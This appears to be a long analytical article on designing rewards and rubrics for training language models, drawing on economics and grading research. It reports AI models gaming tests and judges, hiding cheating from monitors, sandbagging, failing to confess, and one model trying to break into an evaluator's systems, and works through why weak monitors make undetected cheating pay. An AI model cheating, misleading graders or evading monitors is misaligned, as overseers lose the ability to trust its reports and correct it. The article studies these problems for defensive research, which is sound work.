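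Bowers (2019), in *Report Card Grades and Educational Outcomes*, reports a correlation of about 0.5 between grades and standardised test scores, so test scores account for roughly a quarter of the variation in grades. Part of the rest reflects persistence and engagement. This can make grades a poor measure of knowledge, but it may also be why they predict high school completion better than test scores do.

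Teachers can reward effort only if they recognise it. In a 2008 study that Bowers describes, Sean Kelly used recordings of lessons to assess 1,653 pupils in grades six to eight. Pupils who engaged seriously with the material got higher grades, but those who only went through the motions did not. A teacher who sees a class for months and can ask questions seems fairly hard to fool.

It is less clear whether credit for effort makes students learn more. In *Changes in K-12 Grading Research Since 2016*, Brookhart (2026) describes a geometry teacher who counted homework completion as 15% of the grade for one group of students and gave the next group no credit for it. The first group did more homework and scored higher on exams. The students were mostly high achievers and were not randomly assigned to the groups, so the credit may not explain the whole difference.

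A randomised trial with 2,736 ninth-grade mathematics students tested grades based on how many learning goals a student had mastered. Students graded this way could study more and retake a test for full credit. They did better on end-of-course tests than students with ordinary grades. Extra effort could raise their grades, but only if it led to better results. The trial introduced mastery grades and retakes together, so it cannot separate their effects.

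### When a signal belongs in the reward

Economists ask a narrower question about effort, namely when an employer who cannot watch a worker should use extra evidence about what the worker did. Holmstrom (1979) answered it in *Moral hazard and observability* with what is now called the informativeness principle. An extra signal improves the contract if and only if it provides information about the worker's actions beyond what the result already reveals.

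Let x be the result, y the extra signal and a the worker's action. The signal is useless if the probability of seeing x and y together splits into two parts:

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) × h(x, a)

The action a does not appear in g, so once the employer knows the result, the signal is equally likely whatever the worker did.

Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), illustrates this with burglary insurance. If a homeowner's precautions affect whether a burglar gets in but not how much the burglar takes, the insurer should charge the homeowner a fixed amount after any burglary and cover the rest. The size of the loss is irrelevant because it provides no further information about the precautions.

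The principle also gives a reason to remove luck from rewards. The 1979 paper gives the example of a repairman who looks after some parts of a machine but has no control over others. If the employer can find out which part failed, the repairman should earn more when the failed part was outside his control. Employers can also compare workers who faced the same conditions. GRPO similarly compares answers to the same prompt, so an answer to a hard question doesn't lose out to answers to easy ones.

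In Holmstrom's model, better information about effort helps because workers dislike risky pay. A language model in training has no such dislike, but it should still learn from fewer examples if its reward depends less on luck. Holmstrom's model also assumes that workers cannot produce the evidence of effort without doing the work, which is often false for written answers.

Suppose a model includes a section headed "Checks" in 80% of the answers where it has checked its calculations and in 20% of the answers where it hasn't. The heading is then four times as likely when the model has checked, so it is useful evidence of checking. If the judge starts to give points for the heading, the model can learn to add it to every answer. The heading is then equally likely with or without checking, so it is no longer evidence that the model checked.

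Holmström illustrates the general problem with a worker who can raise a measured score both by real work, which the employer values, and by manipulation, which is worthless. The best bonus is then lower than the full value of the real work. Suppose, for example, that the cost of each activity rises with the square of the time spent on it, and that manipulation costs k times as much as the same time spent on real work. The best bonus is then k / (1 + k) of the value of the real work.

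| Cost of faking compared with real work | Best bonus |
|---|---|
| 9 times as much | 90% |
| The same | 50% |
| One ninth | 10% |

By this calculation, visible effort should earn almost full credit when it is hard to fake and almost none when it is easy to fake. A student probably spent an evening writing three extra pages, but a language model can produce them in seconds and can just as easily add headings, a list of considerations or a claim to have double-checked everything.

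### Longer answers and higher scores

Developers learned early in the history of RLHF that long answers appeal to graders. In 2023, Prasann Singhal and colleagues found that rewarding length alone reproduced most of RLHF's improvement on their tests. In 2024, the team behind Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, estimated how style affected the votes. Length had the largest effect, and headings, lists and bold type had smaller ones.

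More recent judges do not always prefer long answers. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run, the panel preferred the trained model's longer answers only when the judges used the rubric, so the rubric mattered more there than the judges' own preferences.

During training, the answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The share of criteria they met for including specific content rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share they met for avoiding faults fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Longer answers met more of the content criteria but no more of the others. These are correlations, but the explanation is simple, because each extra paragraph is another chance to mention something the criteria require. In HealthBench, which physicians wrote, about 76% of the weight also goes to criteria for including content.

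Mahmoud and colleagues also cite a case from *AdvancedIF* in which models learned to add wordy self-evaluations that misled the judge. A student rarely gets a mark for writing "I have checked this carefully", but a judge that sees only the text may count the sentence as evidence.

Some growth in answer length comes from the training formula rather than from judges. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* points out that the original version of GRPO divides each answer's effect on the training update by the answer's length. A wrong answer of 1,000 words is therefore penalized a tenth as much per word as a wrong answer of 100 words, so wrong answers tend to grow longer.

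Training with rubrics does not always lengthen answers. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that answers averaged 364 tokens after training, compared with 683 for the original model and 425 for a model trained on human-written rubrics. It warns that short answers can still exploit a rubric in other ways.

### Charging for length

HealthBench Professional, a newer medical benchmark from OpenAI, corrects its scores for length. The formula is

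adjusted score = score − c × (length − 2,000)

Length is in characters, and c is 0.0000294 for scores between 0 and 1. On a 100-point scale, every 500 characters above 2,000 lower the score by about 1.5 points. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a medical model, applies the same formula to HealthBench Hard, an older set of difficult cases, with a penalty more than twice as large.

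Correcting for answer length changes the ranking on HealthBench Hard. KMed-31B's answers averaged about 4,100 characters and GPT-5.6-sol's about 1,700. These lengths and the adjusted scores imply that KMed-31B would have led by roughly 42 to 39 before the correction. After it, KMed-31B trails 25 to 41.

Developers have already responded to the penalty. *MDIA* (2026) describes a system of cooperating AI agents whose designers told it to cut filler but never drug doses, warning signs or possible diagnoses. Its average answer shrank from 4,383 to 2,789 characters, which reduces the penalty by 4.7 points. The designers did not aim for the shortest answers because those under 2,000 characters had the lowest average score, 0.47, compared with 0.68 for those between 2,000 and 3,000.

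A length penalty discourages padding but not short additions that earn points. Mentioning one more disease might take 100 characters and lower the reward by 0.3 points, while naming an item from the checklist raised it by about 7 points in the medical experiment described earlier. This fits that experiment's finding that halving the length limit barely improved the model's advice.

The formula also adds points for answers shorter than 2,000 characters. Applied literally, it would give a blank answer 5.9 points on HealthBench Professional and 15.7 on HealthBench Hard. This hardly matters when developers compare useful answers, but it could matter in training, where a model that usually fails might learn to write almost nothing. A developer could avoid this by deducting points for answers over 2,000 characters and adding none for shorter ones.

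*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) uses another safeguard, giving any answer with a safety-critical error a score of zero, however short it is. The benchmark also sets the neutral length at the median for the ten models it tests, so this length depends on the task. For its standardised cases, the median is 1,151 characters. But if every model became wordier, a recalculated median would rise too.

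### Right answers from bad reasoning

Suppose a model makes two mistakes in a probability problem, but they cancel out and it gives the correct answer. A teacher who reads the working would probably take marks off, because the model was lucky. A program that checks only the final answer gives full marks, and the training update makes both mistakes more likely.

Over many attempts, much of this luck averages out. Suppose half of a group of 16 answers use a sound method that is right 80% of the time, and the other half use a faulty one that is right 25% of the time. The average score is 0.525. Answers that use the sound method score 0.275 above this on average, and the rest score 0.275 below. Training therefore discourages the faulty method overall, even though every lucky success earns a full point.

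Averaging fails if no answer in the group uses a better method. It also fails if the bad reasoning works reliably on the training problems. For example, a model might try a few small cases of a competition problem, notice a pattern and state it as the answer without a proof. Competition problems often have neat answers, so the pattern could be right nine times out of ten. That success rate wouldn't be luck, but the habit could mislead someone who asks about an unsolved problem.

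Early experiments suggested that rewarding steps could help. In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind found that feedback on results and feedback on steps led to similar numbers of wrong answers on school mathematics problems. But sound reasoning required feedback on steps or a reward model that imitated it. Their best system reduced the share of right answers with faulty reasoning to 3.4%, from 14.0% in the best earlier work. In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained one reward model on results and another on human judgments of 800,000 individual steps. When each model picked from many solutions to harder problems, the one trained on steps chose a correct solution 78% of the time, compared with 72% for the one trained on results.

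In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero mainly on whether final answers were right, with a small reward for format. The model's success rate on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The researchers had also tried rewarding individual steps but gave up. They reported that steps were hard to define and to check, and that using a model to judge them led to reward hacking.

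DeepSeek returned to grading the reasoning in November 2025 with DeepSeekMath-V2, which writes proofs. A proof problem often has no final number to check, and a correct conclusion is worth little without a valid argument. The company trained a judge model on proofs that experts had marked 0, 0.5 or 1, then used its scores to reward the proof-writing model. The system reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. In Fu and colleagues' work on long problems, credit for steps of a real solution doubled the success rate, which is further evidence that such rewards can work.

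These results conflict less than they seem to. Scoring the final answer works well when a program can check that answer and sound methods succeed more often than bad ones. Rewarding steps helps when successes are rare or when the reader needs the argument itself, provided the judge can recognise a valid step. In a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, a program can check every step, so there is little need to choose between rewarding results and rewarding steps.

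### Reasoning written for the grader

A judge without such a program often has to decide whether reasoning *looks* sound. A model can then earn points by changing its explanation without changing how it finds the answer. If phrases such as "let me verify this" raise the score, training makes them more common, whether or not the model then verifies anything.

Written reasoning can be incomplete even when nobody rewards how it looks. In 2025, Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. In the other cases, a grader would have read an explanation that omitted the hint that had changed the answer.

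Training on human approval can make wrong answers more convincing. In a 2024 experiment, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to judge answers that a model produced before and after RLHF. The trained model was no better at the tasks, but people accepted its wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 on programming problems. Those models are old, and evaluators with more time might have made fewer mistakes. But the incentive to give a convincing explanation remains wherever one is easier to produce than a correct explanation.

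The judge can also reach the right answer by bad reasoning. DeepSeek initially rewarded its proof judge for matching the experts' scores, and found that the judge could give a bad proof the right low score while describing faults that weren't there. DeepSeek added another model to check whether the reported faults were real, and the average quality of the judge's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The checking model also produced these quality scores, so they are not independent evidence.

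### Good decisions that turn out badly

People who grade by results can also be too harsh. In 1988, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked students to evaluate decisions made under uncertainty. In one case, a 55-year-old man with heart trouble could have an operation that would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients who had it died from it. The surgeon decided to operate. In some versions the patient recovered, and in others he died.

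The operation offered an average of 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 more years of life, compared with 10 without it. The outcome could not change whether operating was a good decision, but the students rated the thinking behind decisions as better when the decisions turned out well. Those who were asked said that outcomes should not affect their ratings, even though outcomes did affect them. Baron and Hershey called this outcome bias.

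Outcomes are often useful evidence. If the patients of a doctor we don't know keep dying, we can reasonably doubt the doctor's judgment. But the students knew that they had all the information the surgeon had, so they could learn nothing more about the decision from the outcome, and by Holmstrom's test it should not have counted.

In training, bad luck averages out if each answer has its own independent outcome, as in a simulated card game. It may not if the outcomes come from records. Suppose a developer scores medical advice by what happened to a real patient, and that patient died in the operation. Every answer that recommended the operation then loses points. Comparing answers to the same prompt does not help, because they are all scored by the same outcome. With thousands of similar patients, the successful operations would outweigh the deaths, but with a few dozen they might not.

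Telling raters to ignore the outcome is unlikely to be enough, since Baron and Hershey's students already agreed that they should. A developer can instead hide the outcome and ask raters to judge the decision from what was known at the time. Sound decisions then don't lose credit because of bad luck, but the score again depends on what looks sound to the rater.

### Method that somebody can check

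VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* uses the example of a surgeon to explain why both results and effort may be unsatisfactory bases for pay. A hospital wants to reward competent, safe work, but it can't watch everything a surgeon does, and paying by outcome has its own problems. Hospitals can still check parts of the method, such as whether staff counted the instruments before closing the wound.

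A developer can do the same with a model that writes programs. Suppose a working program earns 10 points, and testing it on sample data before submission raises the chance that it works from 60% to 75%. The table gives the expected scores under three rules.

| Behaviour | Result only | Extra point for mentioning a test | Extra point if the system log shows a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests the program and mentions it | 7.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
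| Mentions a test but runs none | 6.0 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Neither tests nor mentions it | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

A point for mentioning a test does not increase the advantage of real testing over a false claim, because both earn it, and it makes a false claim more attractive than silence. A point awarded when the log shows that the test was run increases the advantage of real testing from 1.5 to 2.5, as long as the model cannot edit the log.

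Testing is already worthwhile under the first rule, so here the extra point only speeds up learning. Credit for method matters more when skipping a step does harm that the score rarely reflects. Suppose a program that changes customer records without making a backup loses data once in 1,000 runs. If all 16 programs in a group skip the backup and each runs once, there is a 98% chance that none loses anything. Rewarding only results would then give no reason to make backups, although the company that uses the program will eventually need one. Checking for a usable backup makes it possible to reward the precaution every time.

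If a step can be skipped without causing problems later, credit for it only rewards going through the motions. This is why olympiad graders give no credit for pages of calculation that make no progress toward a solution. Even a useful step can become an empty routine if a model is rewarded just for completing it. A model that earns a point for running a test could run it and, when the test fails, submit the program unchanged. The point should therefore also depend on whether the model fixes the failure or reports it.

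## Penalties for cheating and credit for admitting it

A model whose program fails its tests can report the failure, or it can tamper with the tests so that the program seems to pass. Most people would call the tampering cheating and want a penalty that matches its seriousness. Most would also feel that admitting it doesn't cancel the offence, just as a pupil who admits to copying may get a lighter punishment but doesn't keep the marks.

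In training, the effect of a penalty depends heavily on how often the grader notices the cheating. A proportionate penalty can teach a model to cheat in less noticeable ways, and lowering its score when it admits cheating can teach it not to admit it.

### Penalties and the chance of detection

Suppose an honest attempt at a task passes with probability 0.3, and a pass earns 1 point. Cheating passes unless a monitor (a program or model that looks for cheating) catches it, in which case the model loses 1 point. If the monitor catches half of all cheats, cheating earns 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 points on average, less than the 0.3 from honest work. If the model can hide its cheating so that the monitor catches it only one time in ten, cheating earns 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points on average.

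If d is the chance of detection and P is the penalty, cheating is worth (1 − d) − d × P. Honest work therefore scores higher only if

P > 0.7/d − 1

| Chance of detection | Value of cheating if the penalty is 1 | Honest work wins if the penalty is above |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.4 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 6 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 69 |
| 0% | 1 | no penalty is enough |

The formula does not include the seriousness of the offence. It requires a large penalty for a trivial cheat that the monitor rarely detects, and none for a serious one that it detects more than 70% of the time. The sentences that Carlsmith's students gave did not depend on how hard a crime was to detect. A grader who followed the same approach would give open and hidden cheating the same penalty. If that penalty is 1, hidden cheating becomes the best plan.

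Very large penalties can discourage honest work when the monitor makes mistakes. Suppose it also wrongly flags 5% of honest attempts. The penalty must then exceed about 12 for honest work to beat hidden cheating, but any penalty above 5.7 makes honest work worth less than a blank answer, which scores 0. No penalty therefore makes honest work the best choice.

The usual form of GRPO also limits the effect of a large penalty, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If 15 answers in a group of 16 score 1 and the monitor catches the other, the caught answer has an advantage of −3.87 whether the penalty is 6 or 600. If half the answers in each group are hidden cheats, with the pass and detection rates above, the monitor catches nothing in 43% of groups. The updates from those groups reinforce cheating so strongly that the average update does too, however large the penalty.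 Variants that only subtract the average don't have this limit.

### A penalty that changed the kind of cheating

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested penalties on Qwen3-8B. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target and submit its solution as a program. The task allowed three kinds of cheating, and the researchers built a monitor that detected only one.

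With no penalty, the model learned to cheat on most attempts in the way the monitor recognised. With a penalty, it completely stopped cheating in that way but cheated in one of the other ways on about 26% of attempts. The size of the penalty made little difference, as the formula predicts when the chance of detection is zero. A developer relying on the monitor would have concluded that the model no longer cheated.

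The researchers saw the same pattern in six simpler tasks with a much smaller model. In one task, the model answered questions such as what colour a banana is, and the scoring mistakenly gave extra points for four emphatic words. The monitor recognised three of them, and after training with a penalty for flagged answers, the model consistently used the fourth. Deleting these answers from the training data, instead of penalising them, also left mainly cheating that the monitor couldn't detect.

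Ward and colleagues chose tasks and monitors where they expected penalties to fail. Their results show that a penalty can lead a model to cheat undetected, but not how often this happens when companies train large models.

### A report scored only for honesty

If a monitor misses most cheating, the developer could ask the model what it did, but models don't reliably admit to cheating. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in mid-2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes tests in which models had to find a hidden code in simulated computer systems while obeying rules about what they could do. Every model sometimes tried to break the rules. When the institute questioned them afterwards, the models did not consistently acknowledge doing so, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules.

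OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train models to admit what they did wrong. After the model answers, it receives a request for a separate report, called a confession. In it, the model lists everything the answer was supposed to do, assesses whether it did each thing, and notes any doubts or difficult judgments. A separate reward model scores the report only for honesty, and this score trains only the report. Admitting to cheating therefore raises the report's score and leaves the task's score unchanged. Like credit for saying "I don't know", this rewards candour, but the credit goes to the report rather than the answer.

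A model that can fool the grader of its task might also fool the grader of its confession. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is less likely because telling the truth is usually easier than inventing a convincing lie. In its example, an honest solution to a hard programming problem has a 10% chance of passing and a dishonest one has a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so the model does better by cheating. A false confession might also succeed half the time. But a model that has cheated can point to what it did, and if this convinces the grader more than half the time, an honest confession scores better on average than a false one.

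OpenAI tested the argument with a version of GPT-5 Thinking and a deliberately weak judge. In one task, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to mislead it about sentence length. The judge's verdicts on the letters became less accurate during training. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but these became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every failure.

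Across a range of tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well, so the model must have failed to confess to a larger share of its misbehaviour. If it misbehaved in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess in 22% of those.

According to OpenAI, when the model failed to confess, it was usually because the instructions were ambiguous or it hadn't noticed its mistake. Barak and colleagues found that a newer round of training made admissions clearer on most tests but apparently less clear on a test for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly). In that test, the model learns that a score above 50% will prevent its release. It often admitted that it had submitted wrong answers but didn't admit why. A confession may also omit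 misconduct that nobody thought to ask about, though a monitor might find it in the model's written reasoning.

These were small experiments, and OpenAI describes them as a proof of concept. The argument that honesty is easier would also be weaker for a model that could easily produce a convincing false report. But the judge doesn't need to know in advance whether the model cheated, so a developer can ask for confessions throughout training, including on tasks where nobody can reliably detect cheating.

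### Confession in law

Legal systems also reward offenders for reporting themselves. The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell analysed this in 1994. Suppose a factory that dumps waste illegally has a 10% chance of being caught and fined $100,000, so it pays $10,000 on average. The regulator offers a fine of slightly under $10,000 to any factory that reports itself. Reporting is then cheaper than staying silent, but dumping costs almost as much as before, so the offer hardly weakens deterrence. The regulator also saves the cost of investigating factories that report themselves.

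OpenAI's scheme is more generous. A model that confesses keeps its whole reward for the task and earns a second one for the confession, whereas a factory that reports itself still pays roughly what it would have expected to pay if it had stayed silent. Barak and colleagues compare the scheme to an anonymous tip line where offenders can turn themselves in and keep what they gained.

A developer could try to copy Kaplow and Shavell's rule. In the example at the start of this section, a penalty of 7 would make hidden cheating worth 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. The developer could let a model that confesses keep slightly more than 0.2 points, and honest work, worth 0.3, would still be best. But if the penalty is only 1, hidden cheating is worth 0.8, and a model that confesses must keep at least that much, so cheating and confessing would beat honest work. The rule keeps deterrence at its existing level,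 so it can't make up for a penalty that is too small.

Competition authorities go further with cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree to fix prices. Since 1993, the United States has automatically given immunity from criminal prosecution to the first company that reports a cartel before an investigation begins, if it meets certain conditions. Each member therefore has to worry that another will report first. The economist Nathan Miller found in 2009 that discoveries of cartels rose around the time of the new policy and later fell below their earlier level, as we would expect if the policy first exposed existing cartels and then discouraged new ones.

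A model that cheats alone has no accomplice who might report it first, so that risk doesn't deter it. A cartel member that confesses also has to compensate victims where possible and can still be sued by them, so it doesn't just keep its profits. Full forgiveness in confession training therefore makes cheating easier to see without making it less attractive.

### Forgiven cheating still earns its reward

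The obvious objection to confession training is that a model that cheats, passes and confesses still receives the reward for passing, so the update makes both the cheating and the confession more likely. This happened in OpenAI's experiment with the weak judge, where the model learned to mislead the judge about its letters while its confessions became more honest. OpenAI accepts the objection and says that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it.

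Taking the reward away after a confession would bring back the incentive to keep quiet. With a penalty of 1 and a 10% chance of detection, keeping quiet earns 0.8 points on average. If the model lost its point for passing when it confessed, the reward for honesty would have to exceed 0.8 points for confessing to score higher.

A developer can also use the confessions to find loopholes in tasks and repair them for later training. The developer could also drop answers from training when the model confesses to cheating, so that the task reward no longer reinforces them. But answers with unadmitted cheating would stay in training and still earn their reward, and Ward and colleagues' results with filtering suggest that such cheating would become more common. The risk is smaller if the model confesses to nearly everything, and probably greatest for misconduct that the model doesn't recognise as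 misconduct.

### Confining the effects of cheating

Ward and colleagues' method, GRAFT, leaves the reward for cheating in place but tries to remove what the model learns from it. They add two sets of new neurons to a trained network, one permanent and one removable, and train only these. When the monitor flags an answer, the update changes only the removable set. Otherwise it changes both. After training, the developer deletes the removable set, which should remove much of what the model learned from cheating.

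The monitor determines where the network stores a lesson but does not affect the answer's score, so the model gains nothing by avoiding detection. In the earlier example, a penalty of 1 made open cheating worth 0 and hidden cheating worth 0.8. Without a penalty, both are worth 1, so a model that already cheats openly has no incentive to find a hidden way to cheat.

On the number puzzles, the model trained with GRAFT cheated on up to 38% of attempts before the researchers deleted the removable set of neurons, and on almost none afterwards. The kinds of cheating that the monitor couldn't recognise never became more common. On a version of the puzzles that allowed no cheating, the finished model solved about 16 percentage points more than it had before training. When the researchers let both sets of neurons learn from every answer and then deleted one set, the model still cheated on about 22%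 of attempts, so deleting neurons was not enough by itself to prevent cheating.

Ward and colleagues also trained a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to imitate recorded solutions to programming tasks. Half of the solutions involved cheating, and the researchers labelled only a fifth of those. When a prompt told the model to cheat, the version trained with GRAFT cheated on none of 99 new tasks, while a version trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30%. Without that prompt, models trained with most methods cheated on fewer than about 5% of tasks, and GRAFT had no clear advantage.

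The method can fail if what the model learns from detected cheating doesn't carry over to undetected cheating, because the permanent set still learns from answers that the monitor misses. It can also remove useful skills, since honest answers change both sets. And if the model cheats on every attempt during training, it produces no honest solutions to learn from.

The tests also used models much smaller than the leading ones. The largest model trained with reinforcement learning had 8 billion parameters and gave a single reply to each task. The experiment with a 32-billion-parameter model used imitation, with one training run for each method. The monitors were simple programs, whereas a company would probably use a language model. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026), a summary on Anthropic's alignment blog, also limits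 its claims to small models and simple monitors. The researchers came from MATS, a research training programme, and from Stanford, FAR AI and Anthropic.

### Permission to cheat

Inoculation prompting looks even more like condoning cheating. The developer adds an instruction to the training prompts that requests or permits the shortcut, then removes the instruction when people use the model. A teacher would seem foolish to tell pupils to copy during practice tests and expect them to work honestly in the exam.

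This can work because a training update makes an answer more likely after a particular prompt. If a model earns points for cheating when the prompt asks for honest work, it learns to cheat without being asked, but if the prompt asks it to cheat, it may learn to cheat only on request. Such a prompt also makes cheating likely from the start, so the update has less to change.

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tested this by training a 7-billion-parameter model on programming solutions that all cheated. When the training prompts included an instruction to cheat, the trained model cheated less and solved more problems correctly than when it was trained on the same solutions without the instruction. Instructions unrelated to cheating worked much worse, so the content of the instruction seems to matter. In reinforcement learning, *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that two small models cheated on nearly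 every attempt with a permissive hint, and on almost none once the researchers removed it.

Permission to cheat may also make cheating less likely to lead to other misbehaviour. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that a model which learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to misbehave in other ways, such as sabotaging safety research. Telling the model during training that the cheating was acceptable greatly reduced the other misbehaviour, although the model went on cheating.

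Inoculation prompting was less successful in Ward and colleagues' experiment with number puzzles. It reduced cheating without ending it, and the model solved fewer puzzles than with GRAFT. Inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT in a version where only half of the prompts allowed cheating. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites further evidence that the protection is only partial in reinforcement learning, and a finding that text resembling the training instruction can trigger the bad behaviour later, even if the text means the opposite. A developer who uses this method therefore has to test the model with prompts that resemble that instruction.

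Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, according to the same paper. Mythos Preview still tried to cheat in 7.8% of AISI's test runs. We don't know how often it would have cheated without the method.

### How often leading models cheat

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It provides the most recent comparison of how often agents built on leading models cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes the test's 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent has to free up storage space and deletes a large file that another team is still using. The table includes figures for Claude and Grok from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше,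 ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the same test.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The best models rarely cheated in these scenarios, so training a capable model doesn't inevitably lead to frequent cheating. AISI also found no clear relation between capability and cheating, and suggests that training methods matter more. The Gray Swan figures don't include the companies' training methods, so we can't tell from them whether confessions, inoculation or better-designed tasks reduced cheating.

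Rates vary widely from test to test. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives AISI's results for five models, with 475 runs each. Cheating rates ranged from 7.8% for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI treats these figures as minimums because its monitor may have missed some cases. A low rate can still include serious incidents. AISI describes one model that, given a task made impossible by a configuration mistake, tried to break into the institute's own systems from outside.

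Threatening a penalty in the prompt can reduce cheating but doesn't eliminate it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks, but only 26.1% without cheating. Adding a list of banned actions and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure lowered the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Four models cheated more after an instruction against it, and some of the remaining cheating moved from one kind to another. The models received no training, so this shift came from how they responded to the instructions, not from learning that some kinds of cheating go unpunished.

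Models may also behave better when they can tell that their honesty is being measured. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested models on a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without a line stating that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line lowered Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a test that a model can recognise will understate how often the model cheats on ordinary work.

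## What fairness in grading is still needed for

Confession training lets a model keep the points it cheated for, and inoculation prompting asks it to cheat. A school that did either would be unfair to its honest pupils, yet these methods can produce a more honest model. That suggests an argument for ignoring desert altogether when training a model:

1. Nobody owes a model in training credit for its answers.
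2. A training score matters only through the behaviour it produces.
3. The designer knows which behaviour is wanted.

If all three claims are true, the designer should give the scores that make the wanted behaviour most common, regardless of what the answers deserve. It is probably true that nobody owes today's models credit. But people often use the same rubrics for purposes besides training, and designers rarely know everything they want.

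### Whether a model can deserve points

Some accounts of desert require responsibility, which a model may lack. But Feinberg noted that people also say works of art deserve admiration, and an answer can deserve a high mark in this looser sense. A grader who marks it too low makes a mistake but doesn't wrong the answer, just as a critic who undervalues a painting doesn't wrong the painting.

Philosophers have mostly doubted that machines can deserve anything in the stricter sense. Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that punishing an autonomous weapon makes no sense, because punishment requires something that can suffer. John Danaher pointed out in 2016 that people may still want somebody to blame when a robot does harm, even if nobody is a suitable target. In 2024, Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued that in the near future some AI systems might realistically become conscious, or capable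 enough of acting on their own goals to matter morally. Their concern was welfare, which doesn't depend on deserving credit. A newborn baby, for example, has welfare but hasn't done anything to deserve credit for.

Even a model that could deserve things would have little use for a fair training score. It can't spend or enjoy the score, which only determines how the algorithm changes the model. Unfair grading can also put a student behind a classmate, but the answers that GRPO compares all come from the same model. If models have interests, whether and how to train them matters far more than whether a decent start earns two points.

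### Scores that affect other people

Scores can be unfair to people when they are used outside training. Suppose a hospital is choosing between two medical chatbots and relies on a benchmark judged by one of the two companies' models. If the judge's bias towards its own answers adds three points to that company's score, the rival company may lose a contract it should have won, and the hospital may buy the worse product. The rival and the hospital would both have a reasonable complaint, whether or not a chatbot can deserve anything.

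A rubric's author therefore needs to know what people will do with the scores. In training, the two points for the invoice program's decent start have to lead to more working programs. In a published comparison, readers have to understand that a program can earn those two points without working. The same criteria can serve both purposes, but the scoring rules may have to differ.

Human raters can also suffer from unfair grading, because companies check their work. *Mechanism Design for the Classroom* (Hartline, 2023), a set of lecture slides, treats grades as incentives but lists fair assessment as a separate goal. In one example, 100 students hand in 50 papers in pairs and each review three. Teaching assistants mark ten of the papers, and each student's reviewing grade depends on the one review that the assistants can check. This gives students a reason to review every paper carefully if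 they can't tell which one counts, but a careful student may have made their only mistake on that paper. A company that bases raters' pay on such checks could make the pay fairer by checking more of each rater's work.

### What the rubric leaves out

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot to write to a landlord about broken heating. The rubric requires a date, a description of the fault, a deadline and a reference to the relevant law. One answer includes all four but also threatens to stop paying rent, which could get the tenant evicted. A rater who feels that this letter doesn't deserve full marks has noticed a problem that the rubric's designer forgot to account for. Similarly, Mahmoud and colleagues' judges preferred the untrained model when they worked without the rubric.

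Education researchers doubt that any rubric can include everything a good grader knows. *From "Seeing Through" to "Seeing With"* (2018) describes university teachers who expected to make their standards clear by writing criteria for the whole school. After considerable effort, they concluded that some of their knowledge could not be put into words. The paper also warns that naming some qualities draws students' attention away from others. Training a model on a rubric encourages the unnamed qualities even less, because they earn no points.

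A rater's sense of what an answer deserves can also reflect things that make no difference to anyone who uses the answer. To check for this, the designer can ask the rater what would go wrong if the answer got full marks. If the rater says the tenant might lose their home, the designer can turn that into a new criterion, but a complaint that the other answer tried harder is no reason to change the rubric unless trying harder leads to better letters.

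### Whether fair punishment makes people obey

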